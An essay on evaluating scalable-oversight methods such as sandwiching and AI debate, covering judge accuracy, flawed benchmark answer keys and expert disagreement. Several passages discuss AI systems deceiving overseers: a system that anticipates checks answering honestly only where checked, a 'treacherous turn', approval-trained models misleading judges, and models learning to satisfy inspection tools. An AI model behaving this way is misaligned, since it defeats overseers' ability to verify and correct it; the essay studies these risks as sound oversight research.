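Other participants questioned whether many people thinking briefly would reach the same conclusion as one person thinking for a long time. One of them also pointed out that a human who lived for 10,000 years would not be guaranteed to stay aligned. If idealization changes what the judge wants, the idealized judgment may no longer represent the original judge.

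### Right answers for bad reasons

Suppose three lay judges have to decide whether someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, can safely take ibuprofen for a week. The gold label is "no". Anna reads a debate and learns that ibuprofen interferes with platelets and can irritate the stomach, which makes bleeding more likely in someone whose blood already clots slowly. Ben notices that the debater arguing for "yes" writes clumsily, so he picks the other side. Carla accepts the AI system's answer because it is usually right. All three verdicts match the label, but only Anna's rests on the reasons the label is correct.

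The difference would appear if they were asked about a painkiller that doesn't affect bleeding. Anna could work out that her objection no longer applied. Ben would again choose by writing style, and Carla would be right as often as the system is.

Carla's reason has some merit. People rely on doctors and pharmacists whose reasoning they can't follow, and an idealized judge would give some weight to a reliable adviser's opinion. But oversight is meant to find out whether the AI system deserves this trust, and a judge who assumes it does adds no check of their own.

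Judges like these can have the same score. Let *g* be the share of questions on which the protocol gives a judge good grounds for the right answer, and let *r* be how often the judge is right on the rest. Judge accuracy is then

*A* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*.

Suppose two judges both score 80% on two-choice questions with gold labels. The first guesses when they lack good grounds and is right half the time (*r* is 50%), so they had good grounds on 60% of the questions. The second follows an adviser when they lack good grounds, and the adviser is right on 75% of those questions, so this judge had good grounds on only 20%. Now suppose both judges answer new questions, on which they have good grounds as often as before but the adviser is right only 30% of the time. The first judge still scores 80%, but the second falls to 44%, a difference that could not have been predicted from their scores on the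 labeled questions.

In Irving and Askell's informal trials, a judge could reach the right answer for bad reasons. In one game, two people looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and a single pixel from each. The honest player usually won. But the judge could reliably identify the honest player by asking both to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the image as possible, because people find it hard to invent details that quickly. Irving and Askell call such clues "tells" and warn that they might not carry over to an AI debater.

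In another trial, the wrong verdict had little to do with the quality of the arguments. Two specialists debated whether two classes of computing problems are probably equal, and even the layperson who had been present throughout picked the liar, having misunderstood the question without the honest debater realizing it. In a later debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout. They would not have arrived at this remedy from accuracy alone, since an accuracy score counts a misunderstanding the same as a successful lie.

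Construct validation consists mainly of ruling out alternative explanations. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure a tendency to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair a person's thinking, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Together, these results fit anxiety and make ambition an unlikely explanation, which no single correlation could have shown.

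*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, lists components of construct validity from Jacobs and Wallach's framework. Four of these components suggest ways to check what judge accuracy measures, and the experiments described earlier provide some evidence on each.

| Component | What it requires | Evidence on judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | The measure covers every relevant aspect of the construct | Weak: accuracy counts verdicts but not the reasons for them |
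| Convergent validity | The measure correlates with other measures of the construct | Mixed: when Recchia and colleagues read the conversations behind correct verdicts, some people had reasoned their way past the model's error and others had only followed the model when it changed its position |
| Predictive validity | The measure predicts related things that researchers can observe | Unclear: in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who had read a debate did not do clearly better than chance on a new question about the same subject |
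| Hypothesis validity | The measure supports what researchers already know about the construct | Good: in Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text tasks, judges who read the article did best |

Judges are more accurate when they have better information, as they should be if accuracy measures informed judgment. There is less evidence that a correct verdict reflects understanding the judge could use again, which an overseer needs when the next question has no label.

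### From labeled questions to unlabeled ones

In an appendix to her post, Cotra argued for extending results to cases that labels can't cover. She asked what researchers could do once a model surpassed everyone at a fuzzy task, such as picking stocks, leaving no better reference. She started by assuming that methods that had helped less capable people reproduce the judgments of more capable ones would have a good chance of continuing to work.

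Cotra attached two conditions to this. Researchers would have to be careful not to build the more capable group's expertise into the tools they gave the less capable group, and similar tools would have to work in several domains and for people at several levels of ability. If both conditions held, she saw no particular reason why the tools should fail when a model went from slightly less capable than the best humans to slightly more capable. Most of the research could then take place while experts could still check it. She said she was very unsure what work beyond that point would look like.

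The argument is attractive because a method has no obvious reason to stop working at the level of the best human expert. If the same protocol helped schoolchildren judge like undergraduates and undergraduates judge like specialists, its success would not seem to depend on how good the best specialist is. The claim is also modest, since it extends only slightly beyond that specialist's level.

So far, the evidence does not meet her condition that a method work across domains and ability levels. In the debate experiments, judges who had not seen a text benefited much more consistently than judges who lacked a skill, and the benefit disappeared or reversed for some of the weaker judges. Results this uneven on tasks that experts can check give little basis for predicting how the method will perform on tasks they can't.

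One commenter raised a problem that better results would not solve. Experimenters can create non-experts by withholding time or information, but people will eventually need help supervising tasks for which they have not developed the right concepts, or which they could not understand even with years of study. Readers who haven't seen a story already have every concept needed to understand it, so success with them doesn't show how judges who lack the necessary concepts would do. The experts used in sandwiching, by definition, already have the concepts their tasks require.

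The commenter who gave the contract example saw an 80% chance that solving the sandwiching problem in a way that worked across domains would require major conceptual progress, and feared that the most impressive demonstrations would come from projects that avoided the hard part of the problem. Cotra agreed that conceptual progress might be necessary but thought that attempts at sandwiching could produce it. She did not accept that the problem was probably too hard to solve, because few people had worked on it and nobody yet knew how difficult it was.

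Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of the post. Yudkowsky thought her extrapolation needed very careful hedging, because a successful experiment might depend on conditions that would later change. For example, the AI system in the experiment might be unable to model human psychology in detail, while a later system could. The researchers might have applied only a little optimization, or pressure on the system to find answers its judges favor, and a later developer might apply much more. A powerful system might also change its surroundings so much that they no longer resembled the ones it was tested in. Yudkowsky did not consider the experiments useless, but he wanted researchers to list the conditions during an experiment that its success might have depended on.

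There is evidence that the amount of optimization matters. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval misled their judges more often than before training. Irving and Askell also pointed out that honesty might win in a debate experiment with randomly chosen debaters, even though more practiced debaters would have learned to lie successfully. They proposed training the debaters and selecting those who won most often, but acknowledged that researchers would still not know whether a better strategy existed.

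Yudkowsky also described how sandwiching could test this danger directly. Researchers could try to build a system that does not fool people who are easy to fool, then have people who are harder to fool, and whom the system cannot yet fool, check whether the method worked. He thought this would be informative as long as researchers did not try too many times or use too capable a system. Researchers who keep adjusting a method until the checkers approve may end up with one that fools the checkers too.

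He also required that the system not anticipate that the harder-to-fool people will check its answers. A system that expected a check could answer honestly on the questions where it thought one was likely and mislead people on the others. Results on the labeled questions would then be falsely reassuring, even if every judge reasoned well.

In her post, Cotra calls this possibility a "treacherous turn", in which a system appears helpful during training and causes harm once it is free to do so. She was very uncertain how much near-term work would help against it and called this a weakness of her proposed projects. But she argued that most other research areas did not address it either, and that smaller cases of treachery would probably come first and give researchers something to study. She also thought that a substantial part of the risk came from more ordinary failures, which sandwiching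 seemed better suited to address. When a reader later asked whether her more pessimistic writing about AI takeover had changed her mind, she said she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching, provided researchers used carefully constructed methods such as debate.

Hubinger worried about methods that are too specific to one task. He compared the problem to Go, where researchers learn a lot about AI from general techniques but very little from tricks specific to the game. He expected people who set out to make a model give good medical advice to spend most of their effort on medicine, so he preferred to work directly on getting language models to say truthfully what they know. Cotra replied that a focus on honesty would draw researchers toward errors that people can easily notice, whereas she wanted them to work on cases where the model could do better than its supervisors. Hubinger said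 this made him more convinced of her proposal, but he still worried that researchers would waste effort on product engineering.

His concern also applies to experiments on existing question sets. In many of them, judges choose between two options, one of which is certain to be right. In practice, an overseer may face an answer that is partly right or a question that nobody has thought to ask. A strategy that relies on knowing that one of the two options is correct will not transfer to those cases, however many subjects the questions cover.

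Another participant in the discussion, Rohin Shah, suggested that overseers who can see how a model reasons could select models that get the right answer for the right reason. If this worked, researchers would have better grounds for trusting a model on questions without labels. Cotra was wary of training models to look good to the tools that inspect them, because the models might just learn to satisfy the tools. Hubinger thought researchers could manage this risk if it came only from the training process, but he expected them to fail if the model itself was trying to trick them.

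Transfer also depends on the judges. Irving and Askell left open whether a person who judges debates well in one domain will do so in another. They considered this generalization necessary for trusting debate, particularly on questions with no independent source of truth and against arguments from highly capable systems. They had some hope because the ability to evaluate an argument is different from knowledge, and might carry over to other fields even though a specialist's expertise often does not.

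Irving and Askell took encouragement from the Good Judgment Project, in which Philip Tetlock's team found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, and among forecasters in general, brief training in probability still improved predictions one to two years later. Irving and Askell hoped a similar program could find or train "superjudges" for debate. It might select people by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, people given more time, or experts. Ideally the selection would not require knowing the right answers, but researchers would still need them to check whether it worked. The forecasting project could check its predictions by waiting to see what happened.

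## Wrong answer keys and divided experts

The argument for relying on gold labels assumes that the labels are correct. Audits of several well-known datasets have found mistakes, at reported rates from about 1% to more than 40%. The rates vary partly because the datasets differ in quality and partly because the auditors differ in what they count as a mistake. Only some of the faults they found would make a good verdict look wrong.

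### What auditors found

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 5,700 questions from MMLU, the set of exam questions that Bowman and colleagues used for sandwiching. They took 100 at random from each of the 57 subjects. Fourteen checkers decided first whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option matched the key. The checkers looked for each question's original source but used their own judgment about whether to accept its answer. They could also mark a question as needing more expertise than they had, since 14 people cannot be specialists in 57 subjects.

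"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions have some fault. Only 1.42% of all questions have a single right answer that differs from the one in the key. Another 1.54% have more than one right option, 0.62% have none, and the remaining 2.91% are unclear or have unclear options.

Some subjects are much worse than others. Of the 100 virology questions, 57 had a fault, including 33 with a wrong key, while nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, had no faults. Many of the wrong virology keys belong to easy questions, and Gema and colleagues suspect that an error occurred when a program extracted the keys from the textbook. In professional law, 11 of the 100 questions have more than one right answer, and the questions often leave open which US jurisdiction applies.

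The checkers did not always agree with one another either. For five subjects, Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three of the checkers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for whether a question had a fault was 1.0 in formal logic, where checkers can work out the answer themselves, but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality.

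GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, has fewer known errors. Recchia and colleagues' validators rejected the answers to seven of its 198 questions, and the team noted that one of the original validators had already doubted several of the answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical check that compares the answers of weaker and stronger models and flags questions whose labels look doubtful as a result. It flagged six of 165 GPQA questions. Typically the weaker models answered almost at random while the stronger ones converged on the same option, which the key marked wrong. This could mean that the key is wrong, or that the option is as tempting as its writer intended. The researchers counted every GPQA label as correct because people outside the field cannot reliably tell which explanation applies.

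Most leading models had passed 90% on MMLU by 2025, so experiments in which a model must be weaker than the experts will need harder questions. One source is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that a question went forward only if leading models failed to answer it. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped refine it, and organizers or expert reviewers approved the final selection. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the public could report errors until March 2025, and the organizers replaced the flagged questions before finalizing the set in April.

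That summer FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how the company used its own agent and independent specialists to compare the answers with published research. Peer-reviewed studies directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

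The exam's organizers then checked such questions themselves and estimated the rate at 18%. The rate rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed, so part of the difference between the two audits comes from how they count. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up less than a fifth of the exam, so neither figure necessarily applies to the rest.

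Requiring that models fail each question probably made the answer key less accurate. If contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and models find the true answer to 80%, the models fail 190 of the 950 sound questions. They also appear to fail nearly all of the other 50, because a true answer does not match the key. About 240 questions get through, and about 50 of them, or 21%, have a wrong key, compared with 5% of the submissions. Reviewers who spend a few minutes on each question are unlikely to remove them all. The same thing will happen wherever researchers select questions because capable models or people got them "wrong", and the effect is stronger when the models are better.

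FrontierMath shows that expert vetting alone does not prevent errors. Mathematicians wrote and checked its problems, which typically take a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. In June, after a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) described an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The update changed some problem statements and grading procedures as well as answers, so fewer than 42% of the problems had a wrong final answer.

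Audits also miss errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports invalid questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in MMLU's high school mathematics section, after other researchers had revised both. In many cases the key treats a percentage change as a fixed amount. A car that costs $20,000 and loses 10% of its value each year is worth $16,200 after two years, but subtracting $2,000 twice gives $16,000.

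Reviewing only the questions that nearly every model gets "wrong" takes less work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this with 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams and found two wrong keys, both among the 25 questions from a high school exam. The method can catch a wrong key when the models answer correctly, but if most models make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, nobody will think to review the question.

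### Errors that have nothing to do with the judge

The simplest case to analyze is one in which wrong labels fall at random, as they might if a program had misread some of the answers. Suppose judges choose between two options. Let *a* be a judge's true accuracy and *e* the share of questions with a wrong key, and suppose that the judge is as likely to be right on those questions as on any other. A verdict matches the key when both are right, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *e*). It also matches when both are wrong, because with two options there is only one wrong answer to choose. This happens with probability (1 − *a*)*e*. Adding the two gives

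measured accuracy = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

If one label in ten is wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%, and a judge who guesses still scores 50%. Every other score also moves a fifth of the way toward 50%, so the measured difference between two protocols is 80% of the true difference. A measured gap of 10 points is then a true gap of 12.5 points.

| Share of wrong keys | Score of a perfect judge | True gap behind a measured gap of 10 points |
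|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 10.2 points |
| 10% | 90% | 12.5 points |
| 20% | 80% | 16.7 points |
| 30% | 70% | 25 points |

Errors like these make experiments less sensitive but do not change which protocol comes out ahead, except by chance. If they shrink the gap between two protocols to 0.8 of its true size, a researcher needs more than 1.5 times as many questions to detect it. An experiment that finds no difference may therefore have missed a real one.

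With more options, a wrong verdict is less likely to match a wrong key. If wrong verdicts are spread evenly over four options and a fraction *e* of the keys are wrong, measured gaps are 1 − 4*e*/3 times their true size. Random errors at MMLU's overall rate matter very little to the result of the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which participants gained 18.2 points on MMLU with help from a model. If 1.42% of the keys were wrong, the true gain would be about 18.6 points. Even if all the faulty questions, 6.49% of the total, had wrong keys, it would be just under 20.

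On FrontierMath, a solver's mistake will almost never match a wrong answer in the key, so random errors in a fraction *e* of the key's answers multiply every score by 1 − *e*. Correcting them should raise the scores without changing the order of the models. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that after the June correction, scores rose for all models and the rankings stayed broadly the same.

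### Errors that the judge shares

Many wrong labels are mistakes that other people make too. For example, an outdated medical answer comes from a textbook that the judges, and the AI system advising them, may also have learned from. In these cases the formula no longer applies, because some judges will match the wrong labels much more often than others.

Suppose researchers compare two protocols on 1,000 two-option questions, 100 of which have a wrong answer key. Under protocol A, an AI adviser tells the judge the accepted view, and the judge usually agrees. Under protocol B, a second AI system challenges that view, and the judge looks at the evidence for both sides.

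| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on the 900 questions with a correct key | 810 | 840 |
| Verdicts that match the key on the 100 others | 80 | 10 |
| Right verdicts on the 100 others | 20 | 90 |
| Measured accuracy | 89% | 85% |
| True accuracy | 83% | 93% |

The researchers would conclude that protocol A is four points better, when it is actually ten points worse. Knowing that 10% of the keys are wrong would not help them. If they used the formula to correct for those errors, they would estimate a true accuracy of 98.75% for A and 93.75% for B, and A's false lead would grow to five points.

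The size of the distortion has a limit. Each wrongly keyed question on which one judge follows the key and the other gives the true answer moves the comparison by two questions, because it gives one judge credit for a mistake and denies the other credit for being right. If *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> are the shares of wrong keys that the two protocols follow, the difference between the measured and true gaps is

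2*e*(*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>).

In the example this is 2 × 0.1 × 0.7, or 14 points, which is the distance from four points ahead to ten points behind. Since the shares can differ by at most 1, the distortion cannot exceed 2*e*, so it cannot reverse a lead of more than 2*e* on the full set of questions. If only MMLU's wrong keys count, the limit is about three points, so they could not have produced the 18-point gain in the sandwiching experiment. A key with 10% errors could reverse a lead of three or four points.

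Researchers sometimes consider only random label errors. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares 12 models on MMLU and GPQA questions and holds that label error is constant across models and so "does not affect relative comparisons". The labels are the same for every model, but the wrong ones affect all scores equally only if every model is equally likely to match them. The claim matters little in that paper, which mostly measures whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint planted in the question, and that measurement doesn't use the answer key.

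Gema and colleagues tested whether rankings change by comparing models' scores on all questions with their scores on the faultless ones. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to first, but only 43 of the checked questions were faultless, so its 93% is one question better than the 91% of the models in fifth place. Removing faulty questions cannot explain two larger changes. GPT-4 scored 0.91 on all the human sexuality questions and 0.43 on the 83 faultless ones. A model that gets 91 of 100 questions right misses nine, so it must get at least 74 of those 83 right. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0.37 to 0.94, which is also impossible if both scores come from the same answers. The published rankings show that scores on subjects with faulty questions are fragile, but they are weak evidence that shared errors caused the changes.

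They also found that models did about as well or better on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic, and suggested that the models might have memorized the wrong answers in training. Memorization would produce the kind of match with the key that helped protocol A. But most of the faulty questions in both subjects had more than one right option, so a model could also match the key by choosing a defensible answer.

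Research on online conversations gives clearer evidence of labeling errors that reverse a result. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had language models label 1.25 million news comments as toxic or not and compared the labels with the majority vote of crowd raters. Claude Haiku labeled as toxic 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word "you", but 51% of those containing it at least four times. People address each other more often deep in a thread, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, while it fell slightly according to the crowd's.

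Yue and Vance prove that labeling errors can only shrink such a trend if they are equally common everywhere, but can create or reverse a trend if their frequency varies with a comment's position. In an oversight experiment, the protocol takes the place of position, so what matters is whether matching a wrong label is more common under one protocol than under the other. Overall agreement did not reveal the problem. In one comparison, labels from the model that agreed better with the crowd (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26) showed a rising trend, while the other model's labels correctly showed a falling one. The standard correction for known error rates more than doubled Haiku's false trend, much as the formula widened protocol A's lead.

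### Wrong keys in a debate

In a debate with assigned sides, a wrong answer key also means that the debater told to lie is defending the truth, while the one recorded as honest is defending a falsehood. In a 1975 debate about stomach ulcers, the debater told to lie would have correctly blamed an infection, and a judge persuaded by that argument would have been counted as deceived.

If truth has an advantage in debate, as its proponents hope, judges will tend to be marked down for reaching the right answer when the key is wrong. The better the protocol helps judges see the truth, the more often this will happen. Consultancy has the same problem, since an adviser told to argue for an answer the key marks wrong may be arguing for the right one.

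Wrong keys also distort measures other than accuracy. The agent score difference, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use to measure the advantage of arguing for the truth, changes sign when the key is wrong, because the truthful and lying runs are swapped. If one key in ten is wrong and the judge behaves the same way on every question, a true difference of 0.29 is measured as 0.23 on average, again 0.8 of its true size.

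Scores that reward confidence are more sensitive to wrong keys. Under the logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues used, a judge who assigns 90% probability to the true answer loses 0.15 points if the key is right but 3.32 if it is wrong. A judge who is certain of the true answer but knows that one key in ten is wrong will score best on average by reporting only 90%. The rule rewards judges for predicting the key accurately rather than for having accurate beliefs about the question.

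In training, the effect of a wrong label depends on where the reward comes from. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues rewarded their solver and critic with the judge's votes and used the answer key to track results, so a wrong label would have distorted their measurements without affecting the models' training. In a further test, they rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the verdict in the key, so wherever a label was wrong, the critic would have been rewarded for misleading the judge.

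Debaters who know more than the judge can at least report suspicious labels, as they did for 10% of the labels in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. Those reports are a useful check on human debate's ten-point lead over human consultancy. If all of the reported labels were wrong, they could have distorted the gap by as much as 20 points, enough to reverse the lead, but only if debate judges had agreed with every one of them and consultancy judges with none. Nothing in the results suggests a pattern that extreme.

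### Turning disagreement into one label

The ulcer label was a mistake that specialists eventually recognized. On other questions, specialists who have studied the same material and taken their time still give different answers. To score a judge for accuracy, someone has to turn those answers into one label or drop the question.

A majority vote works well against individual slips. If three experts each have an 80% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But if a common misconception leaves each of them only a 30% chance, the majority is right about 22% of the time, so asking more experts makes the label worse. The answer key also doesn't show the margin of the vote, so a label that all five experts support looks the same as one that three support and two reject.

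The number of raters who decide each label can change a finding even when the data stay the same. Yue and Vance calculated how much more likely a reply is to be toxic when the comment it answers is toxic. The ratio was 2.39 when all of a comment's raters voted on its label and 1.63 when one rater decided. A judge's accuracy may also depend on how many experts decide each label.

Another method is adjudication, in which experts who disagree meet and settle on an answer. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded the process in unusual detail. Im ran AI customer-service agents through 2,160 simulated conversations from the airline and retail parts of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents must follow a company's written policy. The aim was to compare four automatic evaluators:

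- the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the expected one;
- a language model that reads the conversation;
- the same model with the policy document added;
- a simple rule that checks whether the agent changed the database when it should have, and left it alone when it should not.

To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague independently labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing the evaluators' verdicts or the benchmark's expected results. They answered three questions about each: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it unchanged. They agreed 84% of the time on the first question and 75% on the third, but only 65% on policy compliance, although both could consult the policy.

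They then met once to clarify what compliance meant and agreed to judge the state of affairs at the end of the conversation, so that an agent that broke a rule and then put it right would count as compliant. Working separately again, they agreed 74.2% of the time. Whether the meeting helped depends on the statistic used. Kappa barely changed, from 0.317 to 0.306, because both now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to about 63%, as calculated from the published figures. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided answers, nearly doubled from 0.315 to 0.595.

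The meeting also changed the question the annotators were answering. They could have decided that breaking a rule is a violation even if the agent later corrects it, as many compliance officers would. They also had to decide how to label seven conversations in which the customer confirmed a change and left before the agent had made it, and they ruled that the agent should have made it anyway. That rule is reasonable, but more knowledge of airline policy would not have led another pair of annotators to it. Part of the finished key is therefore a convention, and an evaluator with a different but sensible reading of the policy loses points for departing from it.

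Of the 120 conversations, 62 needed adjudication on at least one question, and the meeting decided 80 of the 360 labels. Im kept the original answers, so the evaluators could be scored again using only labels on which the two annotators had agreed independently. Every main conclusion held for handling the request and changing the database, but the order of the evaluators changed for policy compliance. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the change may be due to chance, and Im makes no claim about which evaluator is best at judging compliance. None of the four evaluators did better than labeling every conversation compliant, which matched an estimated 69% of the labels.

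That second analysis also shows the drawback of dropping disputed items. It removed 31 of the 120 compliance labels, probably the difficult cases where an evaluator would be most useful. The remaining key is cleaner but covers a narrower set of questions. Im's result is more informative than one based on either version of the key alone, because comparing the two shows which conclusions depend on how the annotators settled their differences. The study is small, and its annotators worked for the same company, so people from different backgrounds might have disagreed more.

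### Keeping the spread of answers

Some researchers would rather keep the disagreement than resolve it. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied how people judge whether one sentence follows from another. If the disagreements were careless mistakes, collecting more answers should have made a single answer stand out, but often it did not. Varying how much context people saw did not remove the disagreement either. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that researchers should evaluate language models on how well they predict the whole range of human answers.

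Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues more broadly that researchers should take variation in labels into account when they collect data, train models and evaluate them. People may label an item differently because the question is subjective or has several plausible answers, but those who build datasets usually assume that each item has one true label and try to reduce the variation as noise. Both papers concern the labeling of language, mostly by people without special training, so they only indirectly support the same practice for professional questions.

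The idea applies to oversight. Suppose ten radiologists look at the same film and seven think a shadow is a tumor. After a debate, one judge puts the probability of a tumor at 95% and another puts it at 70%. Both judges are right if they are scored for accuracy against the majority answer. If the logarithmic rule is applied to that same answer, the confident judge scores −0.07 and the cautious judge scores −0.51, so the confident judge does better. If the rule is instead averaged over all ten radiologists' answers, the confident judge scores −1.35 and the cautious judge −0.88. A judge who had said 50% would score −1, better than the confident judge. If the evidence in the film leaves specialists divided, the cautious judge is probably closer to what an informed judge would conclude.

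The spread of expert opinions does not show whether there is a tumor. If a biopsy later finds one, that result is a better label than any count of opinions. The spread also does not help when all the experts share a misconception. In 1975, a panel of ulcer specialists would have given nearly the same wrong answer about the cause of ulcers. Collecting a usable distribution is expensive because it takes many more than two annotators, and in medicine or physics each may need half an hour for a single question. Recchia and colleagues chose a cheaper compromise, labeling sentences "ambiguous" when two reviewers disagreed about them.

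A distribution also gives a careless answer the same weight as a considered one. Three of the ten radiologists may have looked at the film too quickly, or they may have noticed something the other seven missed. To find out, researchers can have the experts answer alone, then show them one another's reasons and ask again, keeping both sets of answers. If the three change their minds because they had overlooked a detail, an idealized judge would not have shared their doubt. But they might also change their answers to defer to a more senior colleague, so they should explain any change. If the experts still disagree once everyone has considered the same evidence and arguments, there may be no single verdict for the label to record. Part of the remaining disagreement may also be about how much a missed tumor matters compared with an unnecessary operation, which expertise in radiology can't settle.

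## Value-laden questions

Radiologists who agree on the chance that a shadow is a tumor can still disagree about whether to operate, and so can their patients. Suppose the chance is 10%. Let *k* be how many times worse a patient thinks it would be to leave a tumor in place than to have an operation for nothing. If these are the only two mistakes that matter, the patient should have the operation when

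0.1 × *k* > 0.9,

that is, when *k* is more than 9. Someone who puts *k* at 20 should have the operation and someone who puts it at 5 should wait, even though they accept the same facts.

A radiologist can supply the 10% but has no special authority over *k*. Experts do know relevant facts, such as how long recovery takes and what earlier patients came to regret. Learning these facts might lead a patient to choose a different value, but the choice is still the patient's. An expert who labels the case "operate" has used some value of *k* that the answer key doesn't record.

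Separating facts from values and scoring only the facts is harder than this example suggests. Irving and Askell describe training an AI system on people's judgments about which statements are better. The better statements might include "rain falls from clouds" (a plain fact), "rain is good for plants" (a claim that something is good), and "many people dislike rain" (a fact about what people value), but the rater gives all three the same kind of label.

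More knowledge, more time and less bias would improve a patient's estimate of the chance of a tumor. They might also help the patient think about *k*, but two patients could still settle on different values of *k*. If they do, their idealized judgments differ, and a single gold label can match only one of them.

### What medical advice leaves out

Cotra's main example of sandwiching was medical advice. One commenter on her post, who was more pessimistic than she was, expected philosophical difficulties about what makes an action good that this example would not capture. People mostly agree on the standards for judging medical advice and the concepts for discussing it. Laypeople and doctors both want the patient to recover, so if a protocol leads laypeople to the doctors' conclusions, everyone can call that a success. But if the question were how much a rich country should spend on foreign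 aid, the experts might want something different from the participants, and moving the participants toward the experts' answer would not clearly be an improvement.

Medicine involves choices about values, as the tumor example shows, but it settles many of them by rule or leaves them to the patient. Sam and Vavekanand (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models*, built tests of ethical judgment from medical law and triage (deciding whom to treat first after a disaster) because rules had already settled many of the dilemmas in these subjects. Labels based on these rules reliably record what the rules require, though Sam and Vavekanand acknowledge that what is legal may not be ethical. The approach also works only for questions that a society has already answered.

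Another participant in the discussion of Cotra's post thought that people overrate moral controversies. The participant argued that if an advanced AI system is hesitating over how much of one's income to give to charity, the worst dangers have already passed. On this view, most of the values that would prevent a disaster are so obvious that nobody mentions them, such as not flooding a room to fill a cauldron. If this is right, experiments on questions with agreed answers cover more of what matters for safety than the first commenter feared. But they still provide little evidence about the advice people also seek from AI systems on politics and personal dilemmas.

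### Polarized subjects with factual answers

Experiments can study contested subjects and still use expert gold labels by asking only about facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps people judge claims about COVID-19. The claims came from CheckCOVID, a dataset in which experts labeled claims by comparing them with scientific journal articles. GPT-4o screened the claims for, among other things, whether people's existing beliefs might affect their answers and whether reliable sources could verify the facts. The researchers then narrowed the set by hand to 121 claims, including one that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

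The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States, then recruited 34 judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical ones. People counted as skeptical if they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Judges said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, then answered again after three rounds with AI advisers. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o, two in a debate and one in consultancy. They could cite both accurate sources and misinformation, and judges could not look at the sources themselves. The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after 448 sessions of each kind.

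| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate's final lead over consultancy was significant overall and among mainstream judges, but the lead of just under five points among skeptics was not (p = 0.2). Much of the lead among mainstream judges arose because consultancy misled them. In 76 sessions, a mainstream judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end of only 39.5% of these sessions.

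Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). A judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25, only slightly worse than judges did after debate.

Some of debate's ten-point lead over consultancy could come from a weakness in the study's design. All 68 judges took part in consultancy, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 also had practice by then. Before the debates, they were about as accurate as the full group had been before consultancy, so they probably didn't know more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

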